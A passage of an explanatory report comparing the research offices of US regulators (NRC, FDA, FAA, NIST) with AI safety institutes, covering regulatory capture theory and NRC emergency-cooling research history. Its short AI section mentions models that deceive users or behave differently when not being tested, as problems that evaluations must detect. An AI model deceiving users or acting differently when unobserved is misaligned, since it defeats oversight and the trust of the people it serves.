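# Research arms of regulators as precedents for AI safety institutes: the NRC, FDA, FAA and NIST

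## What a regulator's research arm is, and why AI institutes are compared with one

Governments decide whether a nuclear reactor may run, a medicine may be sold or an airliner may carry passengers. In each case the company that designed the product knows far more about it than the officials who judge it. Some governments have therefore given those officials their own scientists, laboratories or research contracts so that they can check companies' claims. Since 2023 the same problem has come up with artificial intelligence (AI), raising the question of whether the state should run its own laboratory to judge products that only their makers fully understand.

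Four American agencies have long experience with research that supports regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian nuclear power, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, medical devices and most food, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and airlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the government's measurement laboratory and does not regulate any industry.

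### The basic terms

A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to make binding rules for an industry and to act against companies that break them. The NRC, for example, inspects the roughly 95 operating power reactors in the United States and can take enforcement action against their owners. Many regulators also grant *licenses*, the official permissions a company needs before it can build, run or sell something. A utility can't start up a reactor without a license from the NRC. The FDA calls its permission "approval" and the FAA calls its own "certification", but the effect is much the same, so this report uses "license" for all three.

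The *research arm* of an oversight body is the part that produces new technical knowledge, either in its own laboratories or through contracts that it directs. NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2010) recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the two functions and gave regulation to the new NRC. The statute that created the NRC, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 5845*, also gave it a research office and allowed it to do or contract for research that the Commission deems necessary for licensing and related functions. Other federal agencies must supply research services when the NRC asks for them, and the NRC reimburses the cost. A research arm can therefore work without its own laboratory if its staff know which experiments to order and can judge the results.

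*Confirmatory research* independently checks a safety claim that a company has made or a rule assumes. If a utility submits a calculation that its reactor core will stay cool after a pipe breaks, NRC staff may run the same accident through their own computer model. *Anticipatory research* studies problems or technologies before any application or rule requires the work. NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* includes plans for methods to evaluate nuclear plants that float in port, which the current American fleet lacks. The two kinds overlap in practice, since a model built for a future reactor becomes a checking tool as soon as somebody applies to build that reactor.

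A *user fee* is a charge on regulated companies that pays for the regulator's work. Drug makers have paid such fees to the FDA since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. User fees made up nearly 50% of the agency's budget in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

*Delegation* means that a regulator assigns checking work to people whom the regulated company employs or pays. The FAA, for example, lets engineers on Boeing's payroll certify on its behalf that parts of a Boeing design meet federal rules. A government that lacks expertise can borrow the company's through delegation or acquire some of its own through a research arm.

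*Regulatory capture* is the consistent steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. An agency would be captured in this sense if it loosened an exposure limit every time manufacturers complained about its cost, with no new evidence about the harm. A single decision that pleases industry would not be enough, because the decision may also be correct. *Information capture* is a narrower term. It means that the regulator depends on industry for the facts and methods it uses to make decisions, whether or not anybody intends a favor. For example, an agency might be able to assess a product only with the manufacturer's own software.

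### The four bodies

NIST sets measurements and standards but does not issue licenses. According to the House Science Committee (2026), its responsibilities include keeping the national standards of measurement and providing the means for others to measure consistently with them. It does not enforce standards on a mandatory basis (IEEE, *NIST*), so a company that ignores a NIST standard breaks no law unless another authority has written that standard into a rule. NIST belongs in the comparison because it does technical research without legal power, and because the American AI institute is part of it.

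The table below compares the four bodies. Its research and development (R&D) figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which surveys federal agencies' research spending. *Federal obligations for research and experimental development, by agency and performer* uses the same measure for all four in fiscal year (FY) 2024. Federal fiscal years end on September 30. The more recent totals come from the NRC's budget document, the FDA's FY2027 budget request, a NIST budget briefing (2026) and the FAA's *About the Technical Center*.

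| | NRC | FDA | FAA | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over products | Licenses reactors and nuclear materials | Approves drugs, vaccines and many medical devices | Certifies aircraft | None |
| Where the research sits | Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research | Laboratories in the centers that review products, plus a toxicology center | Mainly the William J. Hughes Technical Center, New Jersey | Its own laboratories in Maryland and Colorado |
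| R&D spending, FY2024 | $73 million | $733 million | $396 million | $1,314 million |
| Of which in-house | $2 million (3%) | $475 million (65%) | $45 million (11%) | $1,050 million (80%) |
| Who pays | Mostly licensees; fees cover about 84% of the FY2026 agency budget | Companies and taxpayers, about half each | Taxpayers, largely through taxes on flying | Taxpayers |
| Latest budget | $971 million, whole agency, FY2026 | $7.07 billion, whole agency, FY2026 | $408 million, R&D only, FY2025 (preliminary) | $844 million, laboratories only, FY2026 |
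| Latest staff | 2,802 full-time posts, 156 of them in reactor research, FY2026 | 18,256 full-time posts, 199 of them in the toxicology center, FY2026 | About 4,500 at the Technical Center, 2026 | Down by about 420 in 2025 |

The NRC and the FAA mostly buy their research, while the FDA and NIST mostly do it themselves. Of the NRC's $73 million, $33 million went to federally funded laboratories run by outside organizations, and $23 million went to universities. About half of the FAA's money, $196 million, went to businesses. NCSES does not separate aircraft makers from other contractors, so that figure alone does not show that the FAA relies on the companies it regulates.

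The NRC counted 163 full-time posts under reactor research in FY2025, and their salaries would come to many times the $2 million the survey reports. The survey figure is best read as showing who performs the NRC's experiments and calculations. It leaves out most of the staff time spent choosing questions, directing contractors and interpreting results, and that time may matter more to a regulator than the experiments.

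Research and regulation are most closely linked at the FDA. The agency calls this work *regulatory science*, which FDA's *Advancing Regulatory Science* defines as research on the tools, standards and approaches that generate the data on which the agency judges products. Developing a better way to measure a vaccine's potency would be an example. The FAA's Technical Center has a more mixed purpose because the FAA runs the nation's air traffic control as well as regulating aviation. Much of the center's work is testing new air traffic systems before the agency puts them into service, so not all of its 4,500 workers help to judge manufacturers' aircraft.

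The agencies also fund their research differently. Reactor owners pay the NRC by the hour for reviews and inspections of their own plants, but the agency generally recovers its research costs through annual charges on all licensees. The industry as a whole therefore pays for most of the research that checks its claims, and no single company buys a particular study. Congress has paid for all of the FDA toxicology center's work, although fees now make up about half of the FDA's budget. NIST's laboratories depend on yearly appropriations.

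Several of these research programs face cuts or reorganization. NCSES's *Preliminary federal obligations for research and experimental development, by agency and performer* shows R&D spending falling between FY2024 and FY2025 from $73 million to $41 million at the NRC and from $733 million to $667 million at the FDA, while the FAA's rose slightly. NIST's rose to $8.0 billion, probably because of federal money for the semiconductor industry, so the total is a poor measure of spending on its laboratories. For FY2027 the NRC requested $50.7 million for reactor research, down from $61.7 million the year before. The administration also proposed cutting NIST's laboratory funding by 14%, to $729 million, after NIST lost about 420 employees in 2025. It proposed moving the FDA's toxicology center, which has a $72 million budget, to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

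The cuts at the NRC come with a reorganization. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026) reports that the agency now classes its research office as a support office and plans for it to be "right-sized" and to draw more on work by the Department of Energy's laboratories. The office will also take over staff training, according to the NRC's *Changes Ahead*. Only Congress can abolish the office, because a statute created it. The NRC attributes the reductions to narrower priorities and, for new reactors, to a shift of resources toward licensing, not to poor research.

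### AI safety institutes

An *AI safety institute* is a government body, created since 2023, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes these three as technical government institutions whose mandate is limited to the safety of advanced AI and who have no regulatory powers. Their central work is safety evaluation, in which staff give a model a range of tasks and record what it does, with particular attention to risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The institutes also do research, help write standards and connect governments with industry. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for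 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Federal Budget IQ reports that the FY2026 spending agreement in Congress provided up to $10 million to expand NIST's AI work through CAISI.

People compare these institutes with regulators' research arms because both employ public technical staff to examine private products whose makers hold most of the relevant knowledge. But the NRC can refuse a license if its staff do not believe a company's calculation, whereas the British and American institutes can report that a model is dangerous but cannot grant or refuse it a license. In law, then, they resemble NIST. In their daily work of examining particular companies' products, they are closer to the NRC or the FDA, so none of the four bodies is a complete precedent. The worry about closeness to industry has already carried over to the institutes. IAPS notes criticism that their close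 relationship with AI companies, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

Much of the argument about what the institutes should do depends on the difference between testing and alignment research. *Testing* a model means measuring what it can do and how it behaves. For example, staff might ask it to break into a simulated computer network and record how far it gets. *Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A researcher might look for a training method that stops a model from deceiving its users, then check whether the change lasts in situations unlike those in its training. Testing can reveal that a model deceives people, but it does not correct the behavior.

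Testing is hard to separate from research, because good tests do not exist ready-made. Somebody has to work out whether a test measures the danger it is meant to measure, and whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. That is research in the ordinary sense, even in an institute that never tries to improve a model. A proposal that the institutes should "only test" could therefore mean that they should run existing tests, or that they should invent tests but leave the remedies to others. These two roles would need quite different staffs and budgets.

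One argument for research arms is that research builds competence, because officials who do technical work or direct it closely can question a company's evidence, notice what is missing from it and attract colleagues who can do the same. The argument against them is that research builds dependence. The work requires data, equipment, money and experienced people that often only the supervised industry has, and officials who rely on these may come to see the product as its makers do.

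## How research can make a regulator competent or dependent

A company knows more about its technology than its regulator does, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. People disagree over whether a research arm narrows this gap, making the regulator more competent, or merely gives companies another way to supply it with their own facts, making it more dependent on them.

### Why research might build competence

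Regulators can know much less than the companies they regulate, even when they have legal authority over them. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, quotes an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency explaining why staff consult companies before drafting a rule. Without those consultations, the official said, they would write ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating."

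A research arm's confirmatory tests add facts that the regulated company did not supply. When a government-funded laboratory measures how hot a fuel rod gets, the result does not depend on the company's honesty or skill.

Research can also help staff understand other people's research. The best-known argument for this comes from the study of business. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, used that term for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, absorb it and put it to commercial use. They argued that a firm's own R&D produces new knowledge and also equips its staff to use knowledge from elsewhere, because people learn by connecting new facts to what they already know. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

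The same reasoning applies to an official who reads a company's safety analysis. Someone who has run similar experiments knows which steps usually go wrong and is more likely to notice if the company has left one out. Cohen and Levinthal add that a firm's own R&D matters most when outside knowledge is hard to absorb, because it is complex or its producers did not have the firm's needs in mind. A license application is often both complex and written to win approval rather than to teach the reviewer.

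Cohen and Levinthal doubt that an organization can buy expertise when it needs it, because newcomers must also learn how the organization works and what its problems are. So an agency that contracts out its experiments, as the NRC does, would still need experienced scientists on its own staff. A few specialists would not be enough, because a research office's findings will have little effect if the licensing staff lack the background to follow them. An organization that stops investing in a fast-moving field may also never catch up, because its staff no longer recognize which developments are important, a problem Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". For a regulator, this would mean that the damage from closing a laboratory appears slowly and is expensive to repair.

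This theory is about firms, and extending it to regulators is an analogy. Cohen and Levinthal tested it by examining whether firms' R&D spending responds to how much there is to learn and how hard it is to learn. That evidence is indirect because it concerns what firms spend, not how well their staff understand outside work. Firms also lose money when they misread outside research, whereas an agency may go years without finding out that it has misjudged an application.

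Cohen and Levinthal also warn that colleagues who share a specialized language work well together but may stop taking in ideas from outside. A regulator's scientists could close themselves off in this way, and if they learned their language from the industry, they might also have its blind spots.

### Why research might build dependence

The modern theory of capture dates from the economist George Stigler (1971), who argued that industry, as a rule, acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated regulation as a product that industries demand and politicians supply. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, list the four things he thought an industry wants from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, control over substitute products, and fixed prices. Industries often get them because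 each firm has a lot at stake, while each voter loses only a little and has no reason to follow the details.

Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. He found, for example, that states set stricter limits on truck weights where railroads ran shorter routes and so competed more with trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that the looser states may have had fewer people, which would make heavy trucks less dangerous there. The American government also deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of his article, which is hard to explain if regulation mainly protected those industries. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) describes his lasting contribution as opening up the political analysis of regulation, not settling how societies should regulate.

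If Stigler was right, a laboratory should do little to stop a regulator from favoring its industry. In his view, the commission that regulated the railroads favored them because of who supported it politically, and better science would not have changed that. An industry might welcome the laboratory, because government research that companies can use is a kind of subsidy, and a required test that only large firms can afford would keep newcomers out.

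The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think that people diagnose capture too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they count regulation as captured only if the industry itself deliberately steers it away from the public interest. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. The accuser should also show that the industry meant to cause the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. An industry's gain from a rule doesn't prove capture by itself, since almost every rule benefits somebody.

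Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under *strong* capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new system. Under *weak* capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without wiping them out. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, they suspect that strong capture is rare and that most regulatory systems are weakly captured. They think the most common kind today is *corrosive* capture, in which an industry gets rules or enforcement weakened. Stigler, by contrast, described industries seeking rules that keep out competitors.

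Corrosive capture of a research arm would look like companies lobbying to cut its budget or to end a study that threatened them. Friendly relations between government and company scientists would not count as capture under this definition. An industry that fights to close a laboratory probably does not control it.

Requiring intent guards against loose accusations, but it leaves out much of what worries people about shared research. Wagner, a law professor, describes how companies can gain control over a rule without corrupting or even persuading any official. American law requires an agency to consider everything that interested parties submit about a proposed rule, with no limit on the amount. Companies can submit masses of technical detail and threaten to sue. The agency's staff struggle to keep up, and groups with less money drop out. Wagner calls this control through excess "information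 capture", and it is one route to the broader dependence on industry's facts. She argues that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist and the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

Wagner and two colleagues did a preliminary study of EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before the EPA published a proposed rule, it recorded on average 153 meetings, letters and calls with industry, 9 with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. Wagner's main text puts the ratio of industry contacts to public interest group contacts at more than seven hundred to one, but these averages give about 220 to one. Industry also sent more than 76% of the formal comments. These figures measure contact and do not show how far the rules moved in industry's direction.

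A laboratory should help with part of Wagner's problem, because scientists who know the subject can pick out the few pages that matter. It would not stop companies from sending the rest or from suing. If the laboratory relied on companies for data and samples, it would also give them another way to influence the regulator.

James Kwak, another law professor, argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. He describes a 2010 meeting where a bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for an official of the new consumer protection agency. The other person, who worked for a bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

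Experiments support the psychology, since people give more money to members of their own group even when the experimenter has formed the groups at random. It is much harder to show that the same tendencies change regulatory decisions, because those decisions always have several possible explanations. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully concedes this but thinks it would be a mistake to ignore a kind of influence just because it is hard to measure.

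In a regulator's laboratory, Kwak's mechanisms could make scientists either more or less deferential to industry. Government scientists often have the same training as industry scientists and attend the same conferences, and some move between the two sectors, so they may trust company results more than they should. But scientists also gain standing by showing that somebody else was wrong, and an agency whose scientists have their own reputations has less reason to defer to a company's scientists.

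The political scientist Nolan McCarty has formally modeled the informational part of the argument. In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about them only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. The main result is that outcomes move closer to what the firm prefers as policy becomes more complex. Moss and Carpenter note that this tilt can appear even when regulators pursue the public interest, and that accepting it may sometimes be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

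Governments can also try to change the conditions that produce the tilt. McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, describes the debate after the 2007 financial crisis, in which some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, opponents wanted the government to stay out, and a middle group wanted to strengthen the agencies. A research arm is one way to strengthen an agency. If the agency could learn from its own experiments, it would no longer depend entirely on the firm for information, and the tilt should shrink. A laboratory would then be most valuable in the most complex industries, where it is also hardest to build. Moss and Carpenter mention American drug regulation as a case where information generated by regulation has overcome the problem.

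In McCarty's model, a firm also invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will take advantage of its efforts. By the same logic, a company might study its own product less closely if it expected government scientists to use the results against it.

### What an independent test adds

How much a research arm contributes depends heavily on whether its work repeats the company's mistakes. An invented example shows by how much.

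Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 products have a dangerous defect. The company tests all 1,000 and catches 60 of the defective ones. Suppose also that no test by the company or the regulator ever rejects a sound product. The company then submits 940 products with clean results, and 40 of them are defective. The chance that a submitted product is defective is 40 ÷ 940, or 4.3%.

Now the regulator runs its own test, which catches 70% of defects whether or not the company's tests would have found them. It stops 28 of the remaining 40 defective products, leaving 12 among 912, or 1.3%. If the regulator instead re-analyzes the company's data, it will tend to miss what the company missed. If it catches only 10% of the remaining defects, or 4 of the 40, that leaves 36 defective products among 936, or 3.8%.

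| Stage | Defective products left | Sound products left | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| After the company's tests | 40 | 900 | 4.3% |
| After an independent test by the regulator | 12 | 900 | 1.3% |
| After the regulator re-analyzes the company's data | 36 | 900 | 3.8% |

In general, let *p* be the share of products that are defective, *f* the share of defects that the company stops, and *r* the share of the remaining defects that the regulator stops. The chance that an approved product is defective is then

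*p*(1 − *f*)(1 − *r*) ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)].

The regulator's research is valuable mainly because it is independent of the company's errors, and much less because it is accurate overall. A regulator that tried both methods on all 100 defective products might well think them about equally good, since the independent test would catch 70 and the re-analysis 64. But the company's own tests had already found 60 of those 64, and the company has stopped them, so the re-analysis would add only 4. Even a crude independent test that caught only 30% of defects would do better, leaving 28 defective products among 928, or 3.0%.

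A regulator can unintentionally share a company's errors. If both test a valve only at room temperature, neither will learn that it sticks in the cold. They may also use the same computer model, or make the same assumption about which accident would be the worst. A separate building and payroll therefore don't guarantee independence, and a laboratory on good terms with the industry can still make an independent measurement. Absorptive capacity helps a regulator find mistakes that a careful reader can spot in the company's submission, but even an expert can't find an error that the submission doesn't reveal.

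The example favors testing by assuming that tests never reject a sound product. If the independent test wrongly rejected 5% of sound products, it would block 45 of them to stop 28 defective ones. That may be justified for reactor valves but not for shampoo. The example also assumes that the company is honest. If the company submitted all 1,000 products as clean, the independent test would still cut the chance of a defect from 10% to 3.2%, whereas a re-analysis of its falsified data might catch nothing.

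### Four tests for the cases

Nobody knows the values of *p*, *f* and *r* for reactors, drugs or aircraft, so the arithmetic can't determine how much any real research arm is worth. What agencies have done is better evidence, and four questions help in interpreting it.

Independent researchers should sometimes find that a product is less safe than its maker claimed, and they should be able to publish the result even when it costs companies money. If their research only reassured the public for decades, that would suggest that they share the industry's errors or its interests. It could also mean that the companies were careful, so a single damaging finding is stronger evidence that researchers are independent than a long run of agreement is that industry has captured them.

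Research protects people only if someone acts on it, so it also matters whether the findings change decisions, and in which direction. Informative research should sometimes justify a stricter rule and sometimes show that an existing limit is stricter than necessary. Research that only ever supported looser rules would be consistent with corrosive capture, although Carpenter and Moss would still want evidence that the industry had caused this. If it only ever supported tighter rules, the scientists might be looking only for problems. Bias for or against the industry would not easily explain changes in both directions.

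Companies can also influence research before an experiment begins, by choosing the topics. Every study may then be sound while the program as a whole avoids whatever could hurt them. Who chose the topics is probably the easiest of the four questions to answer, because agencies often record who proposed a project, who approved it and who paid. The answer is harder to interpret, because companies often know best where the uncertainties lie, and a research program that ignored the companies would waste money.

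A final test is to compare regulators that have a research arm with those that don't. If those without one catch as many faults and rely no more on companies' figures, laboratories contribute little. The comparison is rough, because a country without a laboratory may also have a smaller industry or rely on a larger country's approvals. Comparing an agency that has lost its laboratory with its own past removes some of these differences. But if Cohen and Levinthal's account holds for regulators, expertise declines gradually, so there may be little change to see in the first few years after a closure.

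## Repeating the licensee's analysis: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC's research office grew out of a dispute in the early 1970s over whether the emergency cooling in American reactors would work. At the time, one staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reviewed license applications, while a separate Division of Reactor Development and Technology, whose main job was to develop new kinds of reactor, paid for safety experiments. The license reviewers, who most needed the results of safety research, therefore did not control its budget, topics or timetable.

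### The emergency cooling dispute

A power reactor's core consists of thousands of metal tubes, called *cladding*, filled with uranium fuel. Water flowing between the tubes carries away the heat. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the core can melt. An emergency core cooling system pumps in replacement water. The AEC had long assumed that the containment building around the reactor would hold in the radioactive material even if this system failed. In 1967 an AEC task force reported that it might not. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call this finding a milestone because public safety now depended on emergency cooling, with which engineers had very little experience.

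The AEC planned to test emergency cooling at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, a small reactor in which researchers would simulate a broken pipe. The project fell years behind, which Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, blames on weak management by the contractor, a redesign, strict construction standards and tight budgets. Milton Shaw, who ran the division, also moved money to safety work on the breeder reactor, a design that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses and that the AEC regarded as its top civilian priority. Spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Walker was the NRC's historian, and criticism of its predecessor does not harm the agency, but he had free access to the records and drew much of his evidence from the AEC's internal memos.

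In 1968 reactor manufacturers told the AEC that their designs were safe enough without further major research. They also complained that the experiments dealt with accidents that would almost never happen. The licensing staff replied that they could not rule such accidents out.

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four "semiscale" tests to prepare for LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a power plant to prove that real systems would fail. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, so the water had fewer routes to the core. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations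 behind every license.

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, other researchers were testing the cladding. Industry experiments had indicated that overheated tubes would swell by no more than 60%, but the Oak Ridge team found that swelling could exceed 100%, enough to obstruct the flow of water. Manufacturers also said that cladding would survive at temperatures up to 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge it became seriously brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Brittle tubes can shatter, and if the core collapses it is much harder to cool.

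The AEC tried to keep these results quiet and at first withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. When Stephen Hanauer, who led the task force reviewing the problem, asked about follow-up work, he learned that the contractor had dismantled the test model and had no money to rebuild it. Eight of the 12 researchers supporting LOFT were also due to lose their jobs. The *Washington Post* reported the tests in May 1971. In June, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim rules that limited the calculated cladding temperature to 2,300°F and required manufacturers to assume that some of the emergency water would be lost. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons, because it feared licensing delays and damage to its breeder program. Even so, the rules forced some plants to reduce their power.

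The interim rules satisfied few critics, so the AEC held public hearings that began in January 1972. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 utilities, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. A board of AEC employees heard the evidence. The hearings lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

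They also revealed disagreement within the government. According to a meeting record held by the NRC, a staff member named Rosen had said earlier that the computer programs could not predict what would happen if a large inlet pipe broke. Several members of Hanauer's task force also considered the programs unproven. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), two staff members who largely disagreed with the original staff position put their views on the record, as did witnesses from Oak Ridge and the Idaho contractor, some of whom initially disputed parts of the staff's case.

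By the end the staff had moved some way toward the critics, proposing to lower the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and to limit how much of the cladding could react with steam. They based both changes on embrittlement experiments. The AEC adopted final rules in December 1973. The critics had wanted much more, but in 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power (*Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

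Scientists under contract to the AEC, which promoted nuclear power, had therefore produced findings that embarrassed the agency and led to a tighter rule. The AEC's promotional role still harmed the research, as the agency underfunded the experiments, let them run late and hid the results.

### A research office without laboratories

The AEC itself began to fix the arrangement. According to *Seventies*, a history of reactor safety on a personal website, AEC chair Dixy Lee Ray took water-reactor safety research away from Shaw's division in 1973 and pushed for much more money. Articles in *Science* had alleged that the division forbade safety researchers to talk directly to the regulatory staff.

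Congress went further in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which split up the AEC. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) presented the split as a response to growing criticism that regulating and promoting nuclear power were in basic conflict. The bill gave the AEC's national laboratories and large technical staff to a new development agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC opened in January 1975 with a research office but no laboratories, so it had to buy most of its experiments from the laboratories of the agency that developed reactors.

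Section 205 of the act reduced this dependence. Under the text reproduced by OpenJurist, the Commission appoints the research director, who may report to it directly without going through the licensing staff. The development agency must also give the NRC information and access to its facilities to help the NRC acquire "the expertise necessary" for regulation. Congress evidently wanted research to give the NRC competence as well as answers, much as Cohen and Levinthal later argued it does for firms.

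Congress also meant to keep the new agency from developing reactors itself. Legislators described its research as "confirmatory assessment", meaning that the NRC would check whether reactors were safe and leave their design to others. A regulator that had helped design a reactor might be reluctant to find fault with it.

In 1977 Congress relaxed this limit by requiring a long-term plan for projects to develop "new or improved safety systems". Congress recognized that an agency that studies how safety equipment fails may learn how to improve it. But the amendment required only a plan, and the program remained centered on confirmatory work.

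### From a question to a licensing decision

Much of the research office's work begins with a *user need request*, in which licensing or inspection staff formally ask it to answer a question. If a manufacturer wants to use a new cladding alloy, for example, the licensing staff might ask at what temperature the alloy becomes brittle and whether the NRC's computer programs can model it. The research office determines what is already known, contracts out the missing experiments, usually to a national laboratory, and monitors the work. It then turns the results into a report, a change to a computer program or a proposed rule.

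The computer programs, which engineers call *codes*, are essential because nobody can test a commercial plant by breaking its main pipe. A code divides the reactor into many small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat move between them over time. Some of its equations express basic physics, such as the conservation of energy. Others are formulas fitted to experiments, for example on how quickly steam removes heat from a hot tube, and a formula that works well for a small test rig can be inaccurate for a large reactor.

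LOFT let researchers check the codes against a real nuclear core. The reactor produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 in a commercial plant, and its designers generally reduced coolant volumes and flow areas in the same proportion, 1 to 60. Tests without nuclear fuel began in 1976, and the first large-break test with a nuclear core followed in December 1978. By the end of 1982 researchers had run 43 tests. They used them mainly to check the NRC's RELAP and TRAC codes, which were meant to predict what would really happen, and to measure how pessimistic the industry's required calculations were.

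With a tested computer code, the licensing staff can recheck a company's accident calculation. If the company calculates a temperature of 1,900°F and the NRC calculates 2,150°F, either their assumptions differ or one of them has made a mistake, and the staff can ask the company to explain the difference. In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC said that 20 years of experience had shown independent analysis to be the most effective way to review companies' new methods intelligently.

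This check is only partly independent, however, because the company and the NRC may have tested their codes against the same LOFT data, and both must extrapolate to a reactor 60 times as powerful. It is best at catching errors in the company's inputs, equations and assumptions.

It also depends on honest comparison with experiments. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era*, a critic describes a dispute over a cooling test called FLECHT Run 9573. He says NRC staff relied on incomplete simulations of the test when they concluded their models overstated how much zirconium, the main metal in cladding, burns in steam. The agency disclosed fuller results in November 2015, after he complained repeatedly. This is one side's account, but it shows why outsiders need to see the comparisons as well as the conclusions.

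### Research that loosened a rule

The 1973 rules required companies to use deliberately pessimistic assumptions when calculating an accident, because regulators did not know enough to calculate it realistically. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, expected this to change. In a January 1972 letter, now in the NRC's archive, they urged the AEC to remove restrictions based on uncertainty where new designs or evidence showed they were unnecessary.

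By the 1980s the experiments had supplied much of that evidence. Researchers had learned that the cladding would stay much cooler in an accident than the required calculations predicted. In 1988 the NRC amended the rule so that companies could use a realistic calculation if they also accounted for its uncertainty. In simplified form, the condition is

*T* + *U* ≤ 2,200°F,

where *T* is the best estimate of the highest cladding temperature and *U* is an allowance for errors in the code and its inputs.

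For a hypothetical plant, the old method might give 2,150°F, only 50°F below the limit. A realistic calculation might give 1,600°F with an allowance of 300°F, for a total of 1,900°F. The plant has not changed, but its owner now has 300°F to spare and can ask to run the reactor at higher power. Better experiments also became financially valuable to the industry, because every reduction in *U* leaves more room below the limit.

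The research and licensing offices had to agree on how large the allowance should be. Staff from both offices met in November 1985 to settle their technical differences, according to a memo from that December (NRC, 1985). They decided that the rule should require "a high degree of certainty" and not mention the 95% figure they had been discussing.

Industry strongly favored the change, and 19 industry commenters supported the proposal. The NRC said that the old rule was restricting some reactors unnecessarily and raising the cost of electricity. Commissioner James Asselstine, who was more cautious, asked whether the agency should prohibit power increases until it had resolved its other questions about severe accidents, since the change could add 5% to 10% to the radioactive material that a melted core might release. He also asked whether an independent body such as the American Physical Society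 should review the science.

The NRC declined both suggestions. Its staff had calculated that a 5% increase in power would make a negligible difference to risk. The agency thought earlier reviews of the research were sufficient, although some outside reviewers doubted that anyone could fully demonstrate its new method for estimating uncertainty.

Carpenter and Moss would look for evidence that industry pressure, rather than better knowledge, had caused the change. The experiments offer a good alternative explanation, and the NRC did not give the industry everything it wanted. It kept the 2,200°F limit and required companies to report significant errors in their codes within 30 days. It refused requests from some companies to raise the reporting threshold from 50°F to 100°F, and from one company to let errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one error raised the calculated temperature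 by 40°F and another lowered it by 40°F, the company would have to count 80°F.

The NRC also noted that a large pipe break was so unlikely that the choice between the two methods hardly affected public risk. After nearly two decades of experiments and hearings, the research had mostly shown that this danger was smaller than people had feared.

### Research that did not become a rule

Later experiments on cladding pointed in the other direction. The limit on how much cladding could react with steam was based on tests of unused tubes, but tubes corrode during years in a reactor and absorb some of the hydrogen that corrosion releases. From the late 1990s, the NRC paid Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois to heat used and unused cladding in steam, cool it and squeeze rings of it until they cracked. The industry supplied some of the used fuel rods.

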